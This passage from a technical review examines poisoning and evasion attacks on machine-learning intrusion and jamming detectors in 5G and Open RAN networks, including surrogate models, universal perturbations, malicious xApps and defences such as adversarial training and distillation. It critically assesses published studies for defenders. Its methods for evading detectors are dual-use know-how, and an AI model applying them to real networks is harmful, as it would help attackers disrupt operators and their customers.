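With Krum and the trimmed mean, the shared model was wrong about three records in four. Both methods assume that honest updates are close together and malicious ones are far from them. Sheikhi and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers violated this assumption by making their updates resemble one another. HRA beat Bulyan by only 2.5 points on the 5G data, but on a public intrusion dataset HRA reached 96.60% and Bulyan 88.73%.

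These results support combining a client's current behaviour with its history, but they are weaker evidence that this would work in a real 5G network. The paper's introduction describes hundreds of clients with different kinds of data, while its method section divides the data uniformly and gives ten clients as an example. Honest clients are easier to recognise when their data are alike. And if harmless records had the same 1.34% error rate, the network with 10 million flows a day would produce about 134,000 false alarms daily.

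HRA may also be vulnerable to a slow attack like the one on Abilene. A client that stays within the lower distance limit keeps its full score and reputation, even if it pushes the shared model slightly in the same direction every round. The reference model can then shift in that direction too. Most of the simulated attacks do not test this because they made large or abrupt changes, such as reversing every label.

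The damage also depends on how the system combines the models. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three clients reversed labels from CICIDS-2017, but the shared detector stayed close to its original accuracy of 99.96%. The detector combined the clients' models in a forest, so two honest clients could probably outvote the malicious one. The malicious client's own model became much less accurate, which could help an operator identify that client. In *WeiDetect* (2025), a defence that checks clients' models on validation data outperformed other methods by about 12% to 16% when malicious clients poisoned half of the samples.

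Poisoning can also spread through federated learning without a central server. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) examined vehicles that exchange models directly with their neighbours. False labels at some vehicles gradually made models worse several hops away. The researchers poisoned the vehicles whose models had been most accurate, though a real attacker might not know which ones those were.

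Newer attacks on federated models in general can overcome most defences. In *XFED* (2026), the malicious clients did not coordinate, and of the defences tested, only FLTrust withstood them at every share of malicious clients. In FLTrust, the server uses a small trusted dataset to judge each client's update. A telecom operator could take this dataset from its archive of labelled traffic, but would have to update the archive as the network drifts and keep attackers' data out of it.

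## Disguised attack traffic from outside the network

Poisoning the Abilene detector required an attacker to control a site on the backbone and wait for the next retraining. A mobile operator's customers have far less power and cannot see its models or write to its databases, but they can still influence the models through the data their phones send.

### An attacker with a phone and a subscription

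Apruzzese and colleagues call such a customer a myopic attacker. This attacker can guess some of the features a model uses, for example from technical reports, and can influence some of those, but cannot see the model, its training data or its output. The attacker also learns little from the network's behaviour, because the operator combines the model's output with other information, such as the demands of other phones, before acting. The attacker therefore cannot refine a disguise by checking how the model responds.

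Guessing can still work because a real attacker can make any change within their means and need not find the smallest one. Operators also pay penalties if they fail to deliver the quality of service they promised, so an attacker can cost them money just by making the service worse. If one phone has too little effect, the attacker can add more phones with valid subscriptions.

Apruzzese and colleagues had no real 5G system to attack, so they simulated the attacks with public data. They altered raw records, such as captured packets, and then recomputed the features. This kept interdependent features consistent and reproduced side effects that a real attacker would cause unintentionally. For example, when they added packets to recorded traffic, some packets ended up in other flow records, which changed the flows' durations.

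They tested six machine-learning systems, which cover four functions of a 5G network.

| Function of the system | What the attacker changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a slice by whether a person or a background task causes the traffic | extra packets and bytes from six devices | strong effect on three devices, slight effect on the other three |
| Estimating radio quality from other measurements | reported signal strength, or packets and bytes sent | false signal strength made the estimates much worse, extra packets or extra bytes alone had no effect |
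| Predicting radio quality from past reports | one false report a minute | errors built up over ten minutes |
| Recognising how a radio signal encodes data | random noise | strong noise defeated both models tested |
| Dividing transmission power among phones | the phone's reported position | other phones in the cell got worse service |
| Choosing a slice by the network's own measurements | day and hour of use | no effect |

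In the power experiment, 20 phones shared four base stations, and one phone reported being farther from its base station than it was. The model's power allocation then raised that phone's spectral efficiency (its data rate per unit of radio spectrum) by about 3% and lowered that of the other phones in the cell by between 3% and 20%. The allocation was correct for the positions the model received, so retraining would not help, and the operator would have to verify the positions.

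The last system in the table resisted every attempt because it relies on information from inside the network, such as how much delay a service tolerates. A customer can choose only when to use the network. A system's exposure to outsiders therefore depends heavily on who controls its inputs.

None of the six systems was an intrusion detector, but the first comes closest because it classifies flow records. Before the attack, it classified about 99% of flows correctly. The attacker's six devices were about 5% of the devices inside the network, and the attacker could not have known in advance which three devices would have a strong effect. In a second test, the operator unknowingly retrained the model on some of the altered flows. The model became less accurate for the whole network once at least half of the attacker's own flows were altered, although the altered flows were only a few percent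 of the training data.

The six experiments show that customers can influence a model from outside the network, but they do not show that customers can hide an attack from a detector. Hiding an attack is harder than disturbing any of these systems because the disguised attack must still work.

### Changing a flow without ruining the attack

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 common flow features by how much control an outside attacker has over them. The attacker directly controls the flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent, and through these indirectly controls totals and rates. The paper treats the replies, the protocol and the port numbers as fixed.

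Their attack moves the three controllable features of a malicious flow towards their average in harmless flows. It tries small changes first and keeps the values within a plausible range. The researchers tested it on Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT, two laboratory datasets of traffic from connected devices. The share of distributed floods that an XGBoost detector caught fell from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Four types of detector each caught over 90% of backdoor attacks, which give an intruder lasting access to a machine, before the change and less than 10% after it.

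Many flows needed only the smallest change, and in floods from a single source a longer duration was usually enough. The average change in duration was never much more than a second, which Debicha and colleagues call subtle. But an extra second can greatly weaken a flood. A flow that sends 10 packets in 0.1 seconds has a rate of 100 packets per second. Stretching it by one second cuts the rate to about 9, so the attacker needs 11 such flows at once to put the same load on the server. The result for backdoors is more worrying, because an intruder who already has access to a machine loses little by waiting another second.

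In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) attacked a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) trained on the simulated traffic of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They changed four features: duration, total packets, packets per second and bytes per second. The published algorithm adds a separate amount to each feature, so packets per second may not equal total packets divided by duration.

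The random forest caught 97% of attacks before the changes and 44% after. The share of its alarms that were correct also fell, from 97% to 48%. If only malicious flows had changed, the detector would have raised the same few false alarms as before, and about 94% of its alarms would still have been correct. The experiment therefore seems to have altered harmless flows too. A customer can disguise only their own traffic, so the fall in correct alarms is poor evidence of what an outsider could achieve.

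In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) changed the detectors' scaled input values directly rather than working with packets. Alatawi says the experiment measures how sensitive detectors are to such changes, not whether real packets could produce them.

### What the attacker has to know

Debicha and colleagues divided each dataset in half. The defender trained a detector on one half, and the attacker trained a surrogate model with different settings on the other. They then tested the attacker's altered flows on the defender's detector. The detectors caught between 49% and 64% of the altered attacks on average across four types of surrogate, and XGBoost was the most resistant. So the attacker did not need to know which type of model the defender used.

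This setup still gives the attacker a big advantage, because both halves come from the same laboratory network and describe flows by the same features. The researchers suggest that a real attacker could collect public information about the target and build a similar network. This may be realistic for a smart home with common devices, but an operator's network serves millions of phones and is much harder to copy.

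Alatawi's attacker had even more information, since the surrogate and the target detectors were trained on the same data. The experiment used 6.3 million flow records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several earlier datasets. Alatawi used eight standard methods to create altered attacks against the surrogate, a neural network, and tested them on 15 detectors, including the surrogate.

On average, the detectors caught 87% of ordinary attacks but only 44% of altered ones. The paper's abstract gives the attacker's success rate as 41% and its results section gives 56%, but the detection rates for individual models agree with the higher figure. The three most successful of the eight methods each had a median success rate of 82% or more, while other methods succeeded much less often.

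Two detectors performed about equally well on ordinary attacks but very differently on altered ones, so testing them only on ordinary traffic would not have shown an operator which to prefer. A random forest caught 97% of ordinary attacks, and LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, caught 98%. On a test set that mixed ordinary and altered attacks, the random forest caught 65% and LightGBM 87%. Given the sizes of the two groups, the random forest must have caught only about 30% of the altered attacks and LightGBM about 75%.

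Ennaji and colleagues tried to do without either a surrogate or the detector's answers. Their simulated attacker sent slightly altered traffic and monitored the detector's machine for changes in response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. The researchers then chose the four features to change by using statistical tests to look for sudden shifts in these measurements and for the traffic features that might have caused them.

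The method avoids querying the detector for verdicts, but it requires other information that an outsider would rarely have. A phone can measure how quickly a server replies, but not how much memory the operator's detector is using. If the detector analyses a copy of the traffic, its delays do not affect how quickly the server replies.

The shifts could also have a simpler explanation. A random forest does roughly the same amount of work for every flow, so the load on its machine depends mainly on how much traffic arrives. Three of the four chosen features measure the amount or rate of traffic. The tests may therefore have identified features that affect the machine's load rather than features that make the detector more likely to flag traffic as an attack.

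In the fourth experiment, by Dias, Silva and colleagues (*Ataque Adversarial de Evasão a Sistema de Detecção de Intrusão*), phones flood a target while a malicious xApp inside the network falsifies the measurements the detector receives. The xApp has full knowledge of the detector, and the attacker does not need to change the flood itself. The table compares the four experiments.

| Study | Detector and data | What the attacker knows | What changes | Attacks caught |
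|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debicha and colleagues | XGBoost, distributed floods in Bot-IoT | similar data from the same laboratory | duration, packets and bytes sent | 100% → 14% |
| Ennaji and colleagues | random forest, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | load on the detector's machine | duration, total packets, packet and byte rates | 97% → 44% |
| Alatawi | average of 15 detectors, NF-UQ-NIDS | the detectors' training data | scaled feature values | 87% → 44% |
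| Dias and colleagues | LSTM, floods in an Open RAN test network | everything about the model | measurements stored in the controller | 99% → about 5% |

### What the defences gain and what they cost

Apruzzese and colleagues express the cost of a defence on ordinary traffic as a ratio:

T = P<sub>M</sub> / P<sub>M̂</sub>

P<sub>M</sub> is the original model's performance on ordinary data and P<sub>M̂</sub> is the protected model's, so a T above 1 means that protection made the model worse. In one of the researchers' experiments on radio quality, adversarial training and removing vulnerable features each stopped the attacks with T no higher than 1.01. But they assumed that the operator had correctly predicted which features the attacker would change. For the slicing model that reads flow records, they tried defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first model's output probabilities.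 It slightly improved accuracy on ordinary traffic but did not stop the attacks.

Dias and colleagues give the clearest figures on how much defending a detector can reduce its performance on unmanipulated data. They built an LSTM detector that used ten measurements from the radio network and tried three defences. The first kept only the three most important measurements, so that an attacker had fewer values to manipulate. The second was adversarial training, and the third combined the two. The table shows how each version performed on unmanipulated data.

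| Defence | Harmless samples flagged | Floods caught | Alarms that were correct | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 2 minutes |
| Fewer measurements | 1.31% | 98.4% | 90.4% | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 0.33% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 88 minutes |
| Both | 4.18% | 98.8% | 74.7% | 87 minutes |

Using fewer measurements helped against an attack that changes the input in one step, but did little against one that refines the change over 40 steps. Adversarial training protected against both attacks, and combining it with fewer measurements gave the best and most consistent protection. However, the combined defence flagged 12 times as many harmless samples as the unprotected version, which makes it hard to accept Dias and colleagues' conclusion that it does not harm the detector's operation. In the network with 10 million flows a day, the same rates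 would raise false alarms from about 34,000 to 418,000 a day.

Adversarial training on its own looks like a better option, as it did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary data. Training took over 40 times as long, but it can happen outside the controller's one-second loop. However, each update requires this longer training again, and the dataset had only 62,495 samples. An operator who retrains often, on much more data, would have to include this time in the update schedule.

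Alatawi compared adversarial training with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models so that one model may catch an attack that another misses. Ordinary ensembles did not help overall. Attacks succeeded against them between 52% and 60% of the time, compared with an average of 56% against single models. When the models share a weakness, the ensemble has it too. One of the most effective attack methods succeeded against the ensembles 98% of the time.

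Adversarial training lowered the attacks' average success rate to 25%. Two of the previously most successful attacks worked at most 5% of the time, but two others still succeeded in 39% and 44% of cases. An ensemble of adversarially trained LightGBM models did best, with an average attack success rate of 3%. Seven of the eight attack methods failed completely against it, and the eighth succeeded 27% of the time.

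To rank the defences, Alatawi combines three measures into a robustness index:

RI = (BA + F1 − ASR + 1) / 3

BA is balanced accuracy, F1 is averaged over the classes, and ASR is the attacker's success rate. A model can score higher on the index without resisting attacks any better. Ordinary ensembles score 0.74 and single models 0.68, but attacks succeed about equally often against both, and the difference comes entirely from the ensembles' better classification. The index also has no separate term for false alarms, so an operator would still need the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

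The best defence is a model that sorts flows into harmless traffic, ordinary attacks and manipulated attacks. A second model then identifies the method used for each manipulation, and it was right 97% of the time. This accuracy suggests a weakness in the test. All the altered flows came from one software library and one surrogate, and each method evidently left a recognisable pattern. The first model may have learned these patterns rather than how to detect manipulated attacks in general, and an attacker using a different method might leave none of them. Alatawi acknowledges that the second model can identify only the eight methods it was trained on.

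Debicha and colleagues place a filter in front of the detector. It contains 13 small models, one for each flow feature, and each estimates the probability p<sub>i</sub> that someone has manipulated the flow. One version of the filter combines them as a weighted average:

P = Σ w<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>

The weight w<sub>i</sub> is higher for models that did well in earlier tests. A second version, which combines the evidence by a different rule, does slightly better. It raised the average detection rate for altered attacks from 49% to 68% for a nearest-neighbour detector and from 64% to 74% for XGBoost. The weighted average made one combination worse, lowering a decision tree's detection rate from 50% to 39% when the attacker used a random forest as the surrogate.

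The design of the filter may explain why the gains are modest. If an attacker changes only the duration of a flow, three rates also change, so four of the 13 features are different. If the models for these four output a probability of 0.9 and the other nine output 0.2, the average with equal weights is 0.42, and the filter lets the flow through. Unequal weights are meant to prevent this, but each model still uses only one feature and cannot detect an unusual combination.

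The filter makes processing about 2.3 times slower than with a single classifier. Debicha and colleagues argue that it preserves performance on ordinary traffic because the detector behind it does not change. But the filter can mistake harmless traffic for manipulated traffic, and their reported detection rates do not reflect such mistakes.

Ennaji and colleagues tried an isolation forest as a safeguard. This anomaly detector, which looks for cases that are easy to separate from the rest, caught only 16% of the altered traffic. They take this as proof that the attack is nearly undetectable, but they had trained the isolation forest on altered as well as harmless traffic, so the altered traffic may not have been unusual enough to stand out.

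### Attackers who do not respond to the defence

The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defences. Debicha and colleagues' attacker prepared the altered flows with a surrogate model that had no filter. Alatawi created the altered flows against an unprotected neural network and used the same eight methods to train and test the defences. Dias and colleagues also used one set of methods, two in their case, for both training and testing.

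A real attacker could add a copy of the filter to the surrogate, or look for changes that fool several protected models at once. The tests don't rule out that this might work. In the simulation by Rivas and colleagues, updates helped less once the attacker had responded. The 3% success rate against Alatawi's best ensemble therefore measures protection against familiar attacks, and an attacker who studies the ensemble may do much better.

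A detector that relies on features the sender cannot control depends less on predicting the attack. Such features protected the slicing system that used the network's own measurements. A flow-based detector has fewer of them, since an attacker can indirectly influence even the size of a server's replies by changing the requests. Dropping useful features can also cause false alarms, as it did in the Open RAN test.

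### Benchmark datasets and 5G networks

Some studies propose detectors for 5G but use data from entirely different networks. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System Leveraging Dynamic Neural Models with Adversarial Learning*, Neha and Bhatia (2025) describe a detector for 5G and 6G networks that adapts to new attacks. They tested it only on NSL-KDD, which contains no 5G or 6G traffic, and their abstract reports 82.33% accuracy in classifying traffic by attack type.

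NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset drawn from simulated traffic on a US Air Force network. Its attacks include attempts to gain administrator rights on a single computer, and its features include details that a mobile operator cannot read from customers' encrypted traffic, such as the number of failed logins. It has no base stations, slices or signalling between phones and a mobile core, so a detector cannot learn from it to recognise attacks on phones that use forged signalling messages.

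The harmless traffic is just as important, because a detector's false-positive rate depends on what people normally do on the network. NSL-KDD predates smartphones and video streaming, so even if a detector were 100% accurate on these data, an operator would not know how many false alarms to expect from today's customers.

The paper is also inconsistent about the detector's results on NSL-KDD. Its results table gives an accuracy of 99.92% on the original data, 82.70% on test data that included attacks missing from training, and 53.7% after the researchers gave a fifth of the data wrong labels, but the text swaps the last two figures. If the table is right, the detector coped fairly well with unfamiliar attacks, for which a random forest reached only 48.6%. But poisoning reduced its accuracy by almost half, which does not fit the abstract's claim that it resists poisoning. The "adversarial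 learning" in the title refers to a pair of competing neural networks that generate extra training data, and the experiments did not test evasion.

UNSW-NB15 is newer (2015) and has more varied attacks, but a traffic generator in an Australian laboratory produced them, and the dataset also lacks mobile signalling. Such datasets remain useful for comparing two algorithms under equal conditions or finding errors in a method. An evasion attack that fails on them probably needs more work, and there is little reason to use a defence that fails on them. But success on these datasets does not show that an attack or defence will work on an operator's network.

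Merging datasets does not remove the problem. NF-UQ-NIDS, which Alatawi used, combines flow records from UNSW-NB15, Bot-IoT, ToN-IoT and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The experiments by Debicha and colleagues and by Ennaji and colleagues took their data from the last three. Because the three studies drew on the same few laboratory networks, their broad agreement that detectors are easy to fool is weaker evidence than if each had used an independent network.

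Dias and colleagues recorded their own data instead of using public datasets, because none of the available flood data came from an Open RAN network. They used a working test network in Brazil, with a commercial radio unit and open-source software for the rest of the base station and the core. This gave them the right kind of measurements, but from a very small network. A single-board computer with a 5G module acted as the phone, and the harmless traffic came from high-bandwidth uses such as 4K video and live streams. A flood of connection requests is much easier to distinguish from a video stream than from the traffic of thousands of phones that are browsing, calling and moving between cells. The researchers plan to repeat the test with several phones.

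## A jamming detector misled inside an Open RAN controller

In the flood experiment by Dias and colleagues, the malicious xApp had complete information about the detector it attacked. In an experiment published in December 2025, Gajjar and colleagues gave their malicious xApp access only to a jamming detector's inputs and outputs, with a new input arriving about every half second. The xApp still misled the detector, but it had to change the data a great deal.

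A jammer transmits on the frequency that phones use to reach the base station, so their data arrive with errors. The detector, an xApp on the fast controller, classifies each input as clean or jammed. The result affects the base station's modulation and coding scheme, which sets how many bits each radio symbol carries and how much redundancy protects them. The base station keeps a fixed, fast scheme unless the detector reports jamming, in which case it adapts the scheme to the conditions, which keeps the error rate low. One version of the detector reads spectrograms of 128 by 128 pixels, and the other reads four KPIs: the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, the throughput, the share of data blocks with errors, and the scheme in use.

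### What the white-box studies had shown

In the first tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the model. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), Sapavath, Kim and colleagues let a malicious xApp alter images of radio signals in a shared database before another xApp classified the interference in them. On synthetic 5G signals, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.9% to zero when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4%. The researchers simulated the effects on the network.

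In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), Chiejina, Kim and colleagues used real radio equipment and an earlier build of the jamming detector. With changes to the input limited to ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for KPIs. Throughput dropped and more blocks arrived with errors. The researchers suggest that spectrograms were easier to attack because they offer 16,384 pixels to change, compared with 60 KPI readings.

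Chiejina and colleagues consider it practical to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the model because Open RAN is open. But a supplier can use open interfaces without publishing its model. The three studies are also not independent, because they share a laboratory and a senior researcher, Vijay Shah.

*Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms* (Kakani, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) provides some outside support. On an open-source testbed, a malicious xApp altered KPIs and cut a detection xApp's accuracy from 92% to 16%. A separate defence xApp restored accuracy to as much as 84%.

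### What the malicious application can see and change

In the 2025 experiment, the malicious xApp does not know the detector's structure, weights or training data. In a July 2026 talk, Gajjar and colleagues added that it cannot send its own queries to the detector. The xApp can read the detector's inputs and classifications, and write altered inputs into the shared database.

Many xApps have good reason to read the same measurements, but few need to overwrite measurements that another xApp depends on. In the 2024 testbed, xApps could read, write and modify the stored data through the shared data layer. Open RAN's security rules call for role-based access, so on an operator's controller the attacker would need a role with too many permissions, a forged certificate or a compromised supplier. Gajjar and colleagues cite breaches at operators as evidence that such lapses happen, but those breaches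 involved other systems.

*Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes the shared data layer as "semi-standardised", so permissions may well differ between products. The experiment shows how much damage an xApp can do once access control has failed, but none of these studies measured how often controllers in service grant write access this broad.

An xApp with this much access could also replace a jammed spectrogram with an older, clean one, which requires no machine learning. A small, calculated change has an advantage over this cruder attack only if the controller checks whether stored data are plausible or repeated. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes such checks, but Gajjar and colleagues left them for future work.

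### Copying the detector

The malicious xApp records the detector's inputs and classifications, trains several surrogate models on them and keeps the one that matches the detector most often. The researchers tested four standard designs that require no knowledge of the detector, and a fifth with the same structure as the detector to represent the attacker's best case. DenseNet, a large image-recognition network, matched the detector on 99.6% of inputs. The figure was 98.8% for ResNet, another large network, 82.8% for the smaller MobileNet and 62.3% for a network with a single layer.

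Surrogates that agreed closely with the detector did not always produce successful attacks. When the researchers used each surrogate to prepare one fixed change for all inputs, with ε = 0.5, the DenseNet version lowered the detector's accuracy to 37.3%. The ResNet version lowered it only to 76.4%, a smaller drop than the single-layer network caused (to 72.0%). Two models can classify ordinary spectrograms the same way and still classify altered ones differently. An attacker who cannot query the detector cannot test for this in advance, but can see whether the detector's classifications change once the attack has started.

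The surrogates also had favourable training data. They learned from the detector's classifications of 3,000 spectrograms, the size of the whole dataset, so their training data probably included the recordings used to train the detector. For the KPI version, the attacker observed only half of the 2,910 examples, and the surrogate's output still matched the detector's 97.7% of the time.

### One change that works on most inputs

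An ordinary evasion attack calculates a separate change for each input. A universal perturbation is a single change u that the attacker adds to every input x. For a model f, it has to satisfy

‖u‖ ≤ ε and P<sub>x</sub>( f(x + u) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − ζ

where ε again limits the size of the change and ζ is the share of inputs on which it may fail. With ζ = 0.1, the change must alter the verdict on at least 90% of inputs.

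The simple flow detector described earlier, which raises an alarm when 2 × rate + 1 × duration exceeds 3, shows why such a change can exist. Lowering both features by 0.1 reduces every flow's score by 0.3, so the same change hides every attack that scored between 3 and 3.3. A neural network has a curved boundary between its classes, so a change that works near one input may not work near another.

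In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found, for each of six image-recognition networks, a single "universal" change that altered the network's verdict on most new images, with rates from 78% to 94%. No pixel value changed by more than 10, and the largest value in an image was typically about 250. In a related test with one of the networks, a universal change altered 85% of verdicts, while random noise of the same overall size altered 10%.

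They explain this by saying that the boundaries near different images face in similar directions, so the same change can move many images across a boundary. Changes calculated for one network also worked on others, though less well. Those calculated for VGG-19 altered between 54% and 74% of the other networks' classifications. An attacker who has only a surrogate model depends on this transfer.

### Why time decides

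The fast controller must complete its loop within a second. Chiejina and colleagues timed each step for both versions of the detector:

| Step | Spectrogram version | KPI version |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data from the base station | 272 ms | 52 ms |
| Forward the data for processing | 133 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Process and store them | 97 ms | 1 ms |
| Reach a verdict | 44 ms | 2 ms |
| Send the decision to the base station | 0.03 ms | 0.01 ms |
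| Total | 546 ms | 56 ms |

The malicious xApp has to alter the data after the controller stores them and before the detector reads them. In the 2025 experiment, calculating a change for a single spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with MobileNet and 4 seconds with DenseNet, even with the fastest method. While the xApp works on one spectrogram, others pass untouched. If a new input arrives every t seconds and each calculation takes c seconds, the share that escapes is

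1 − t/c

The published shares, 64.5% for MobileNet and 87.5% for DenseNet, are consistent with one spectrogram every half second. For DenseNet, 1 − 0.5/4 = 87.5%. A universal perturbation avoids the delay because the xApp calculates it in advance and only has to add it to each input, though the xApp must still write the result back in time.

This limit depends on the attacker's hardware and choice of surrogate. The testbed's controller ran on a server with a 24-core processor, and its description mentions no graphics processor, which would probably make these calculations much faster. The white-box attack of 2024 calculated a new change for each spectrogram in real time because it used the detector's own small network. In that attack, a one-step method reduced throughput slightly more than a five-step one, which Chiejina and colleagues attribute to the extra time the five steps took.

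A small surrogate might therefore be fast enough. With the single-layer network and a limit of ε = 0.3, separate changes for each input lowered accuracy to 56.8%, while the universal change from DenseNet lowered it only to 74.5%. The separate changes were, on average, about three times as large as the universal one. Detectors that read KPIs are even easier to attack in real time because their inputs and models are so small. Kakani and colleagues altered KPIs in real time with the Carlini–Wagner method, the slowest method that Gajjar and colleagues timed on spectrograms.

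### How much the detector's accuracy fell

The table gives the detector's accuracy on altered spectrograms. The second column applies to an attacker who has time to calculate a change for every input. The last column shows the attacker's best case, in which the surrogate has the same structure as the detector.

| Limit ε | DenseNet, separate changes | DenseNet, universal change | MobileNet, universal change | Detector's own structure, universal change |
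|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 89.2% | 92.7% | 72.9% |
| 0.3 | 39.8% | 74.5% | 84.7% | 60.3% |
| 0.5 | 22.1% | 37.3% | 59.8% | 35.8% |

At ε = 0.5, the attack was only 1.5 percentage points less effective when the attacker did not know the detector's structure. The universal change from DenseNet had almost no effect at ε = 0.1, where the 2024 white-box attack had reduced accuracy to zero.

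Accuracy alone does not show how many jammed signals the detector missed. The dataset contains equal numbers of clean and jammed spectrograms. If the test data did too, an accuracy of 37.3% means that the false-negative and false-positive rates add up to 2 × 62.7%, or about 125%. Since neither rate can exceed 100%, the detector missed between about a quarter and all of the jammed signals, and wrongly flagged between about a quarter and all of the clean ones. An attacker who wants to hide a jammer needs the detector to miss jammed signals, and false alarms could alert the operator.

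The limit of 0.5 is very large. The published figures fit pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so a medium-grey pixel could turn black or white. The limit in the image study was about 4% of the largest value, less than a tenth as much. Most pixels changed by less than the limit allowed. Gajjar and colleagues report an average distance of 0.159 for the DenseNet change, which appears to be an average per pixel, or about a sixth of the scale. (The formula they give would produce values many times larger for pictures of this size.)

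They argue that universal changes do more harm than separate ones of similar average size. This holds on average for the four standard surrogates, but not for ResNet. Its separate changes at ε = 0.2 lowered accuracy to 50.3%, while its universal change at ε = 0.5 lowered it only to 76.4%. They report no comparison with random noise. With changes this large, some of the damage may come simply from degrading the picture.

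*CITADEL* (2026) also found that small transferred changes achieve little against another jamming detector, built for industrial networks. The attackers trained surrogates on similar data and could make only physically possible changes. At ε = 0.1, fewer than 2% of altered signals escaped detection in each of seven jamming categories. The two detectors use different data, so their ε values may not be comparable, but neither study suggests that a barely noticeable change is enough for an attacker without inside knowledge.

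An attacker has less need to hide changes to spectrograms in a controller than changes to a photograph, because nobody looks at the spectrograms before the detector processes them. Even a large change may get through if no software checks for it.

### Effects on the network

Gajjar and colleagues then ran the attack over the air, with a phone sending data to a base station while a jammer transmitted. Without the attack, the detector recognised the jamming and the base station adapted its scheme. With the universal change, the detector missed the jamming, so the base station kept the fixed scheme. More blocks then arrived with errors, and throughput fell. Separate changes for each input had an inconsistent effect because many spectrograms reached the detector unaltered. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no average loss.

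The researchers used MobileNet for this test because DenseNet was too slow to calculate a separate change for each input. As a result, they never tested the most effective universal change, which came from DenseNet, over the air, although DenseNet's slowness would not have mattered once that change had been calculated.

The loss of throughput also depends on how the base station uses the detector's output. Base stations normally adapt their scheme to radio conditions continuously, without waiting for a jamming detector. The researchers modified the software so that the detector's output could switch the base station between adaptive and fixed schemes. In a network that always adapts, a missed jammer would not cause this particular loss, though it could delay other responses, such as a change of frequency.

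The testbed had one phone, one base station and one jammer, and it ran 4G software on a narrow 5 MHz channel. A connection speed test generated the traffic. Spectrograms reach the controller only if the base station's distributed unit does all the radio signal processing. In the split that the O-RAN Alliance favours, the radio unit does part of that processing, and the controller mostly receives KPIs. The KPI version of the detector is therefore closer to what an operator would run. The paper gives far less detail about this version, but reports that a universal change succeeded there too.

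A second experiment targeted an rApp that saves power by switching off extra cells when demand is low. It runs on the slow controller and reads how busy each cell is. It has six possible outputs, so the attacker aimed for one particular wrong output. With ε = 0.5 and a MobileNet surrogate, the universal change produced that output 69% of the time and some wrong output 90% of the time. In an emulated network, the attack switched off two of six extra cells at a busy hour. Their users moved to a cell that was already in use, and throughput dropped. Speed matters less on this controller, but calculating separate changes for 500 inputs still took almost 30 minutes, so a universal change would be much more practical for an attack on thousands of cells.

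### Adversarial training and defensive distillation

The 2024 study had recommended defensive distillation, which restored accuracy to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for KPIs. In its usual form, the method begins with a first model that turns its internal scores z into probabilities using a temperature T:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T)

A high temperature T makes the probabilities more even. A second model learns to reproduce them at the same temperature, and the operator then runs it at T = 1. Because the scores are divided by T during training, the second model has to learn much larger scores to produce the same probabilities. With T = 100, it needs scores of 400 and 0 where an ordinary model needs 4 and 0. At T = 1, these scores put the probability of the first class so close to 1 that a small change to the input has no measurable effect on it,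 which leaves an attacker almost no gradient to follow.

But the boundary between the classes may have barely moved. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested the method on handwritten digits, where it had cut one attack's success rate to 0.45%. They divided the scores by T again before calculating the gradient, made two other small adjustments, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also from 2016, they defeated distillation with examples transferred from a different model. A surrogate trained without distillation has ordinary gradients, so the defence does not hinder an attacker who uses it to calculate examples.

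This probably explains the good result from 2024. Chiejina and colleagues tested distillation against a one-step gradient method and a five-step version of it. Papernot and McDaniel had already reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that distillation withstands the one-step method. Neither result shows that distillation would withstand an attacker who adapts to it or uses a surrogate model.

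Distillation helped little against the 2025 surrogate attack. Gajjar and colleagues counted an attack as successful once it cut accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing. Their figures imply that this took an average change of about 0.19 against the unprotected detector, 0.24 after distillation and 0.35 after adversarial training. Both defences forced the attacker to make larger changes, but neither stopped the attack.

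Adversarial training had performed worse than distillation in 2024. The way the researchers trained the model may explain the difference. In 2024 they trained it on examples altered by one small amount, ε = 0.02, then attacked it with changes up to five times as large. In 2025 they used seven amounts from 0.02 to 0.5, adding 10,500 altered spectrograms to 1,500 ordinary ones.

The newer test also favoured the defender, who generated the training examples with the same type of surrogate as the attacker. The paper does not report how many clean signals the protected detector flagged, so an operator cannot tell how many extra false alarms the protection would cause. The protection does have one clear benefit, because an average change of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 should be much easier for a separate check to detect than one of 0.19.

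### Whether model updates would spoil the attack

The attacker calculates a universal change to fit a particular model, and every update alters that model. Gajjar and colleagues mention that frequent updates could make the attack's effects short-lived, but they did not test this.

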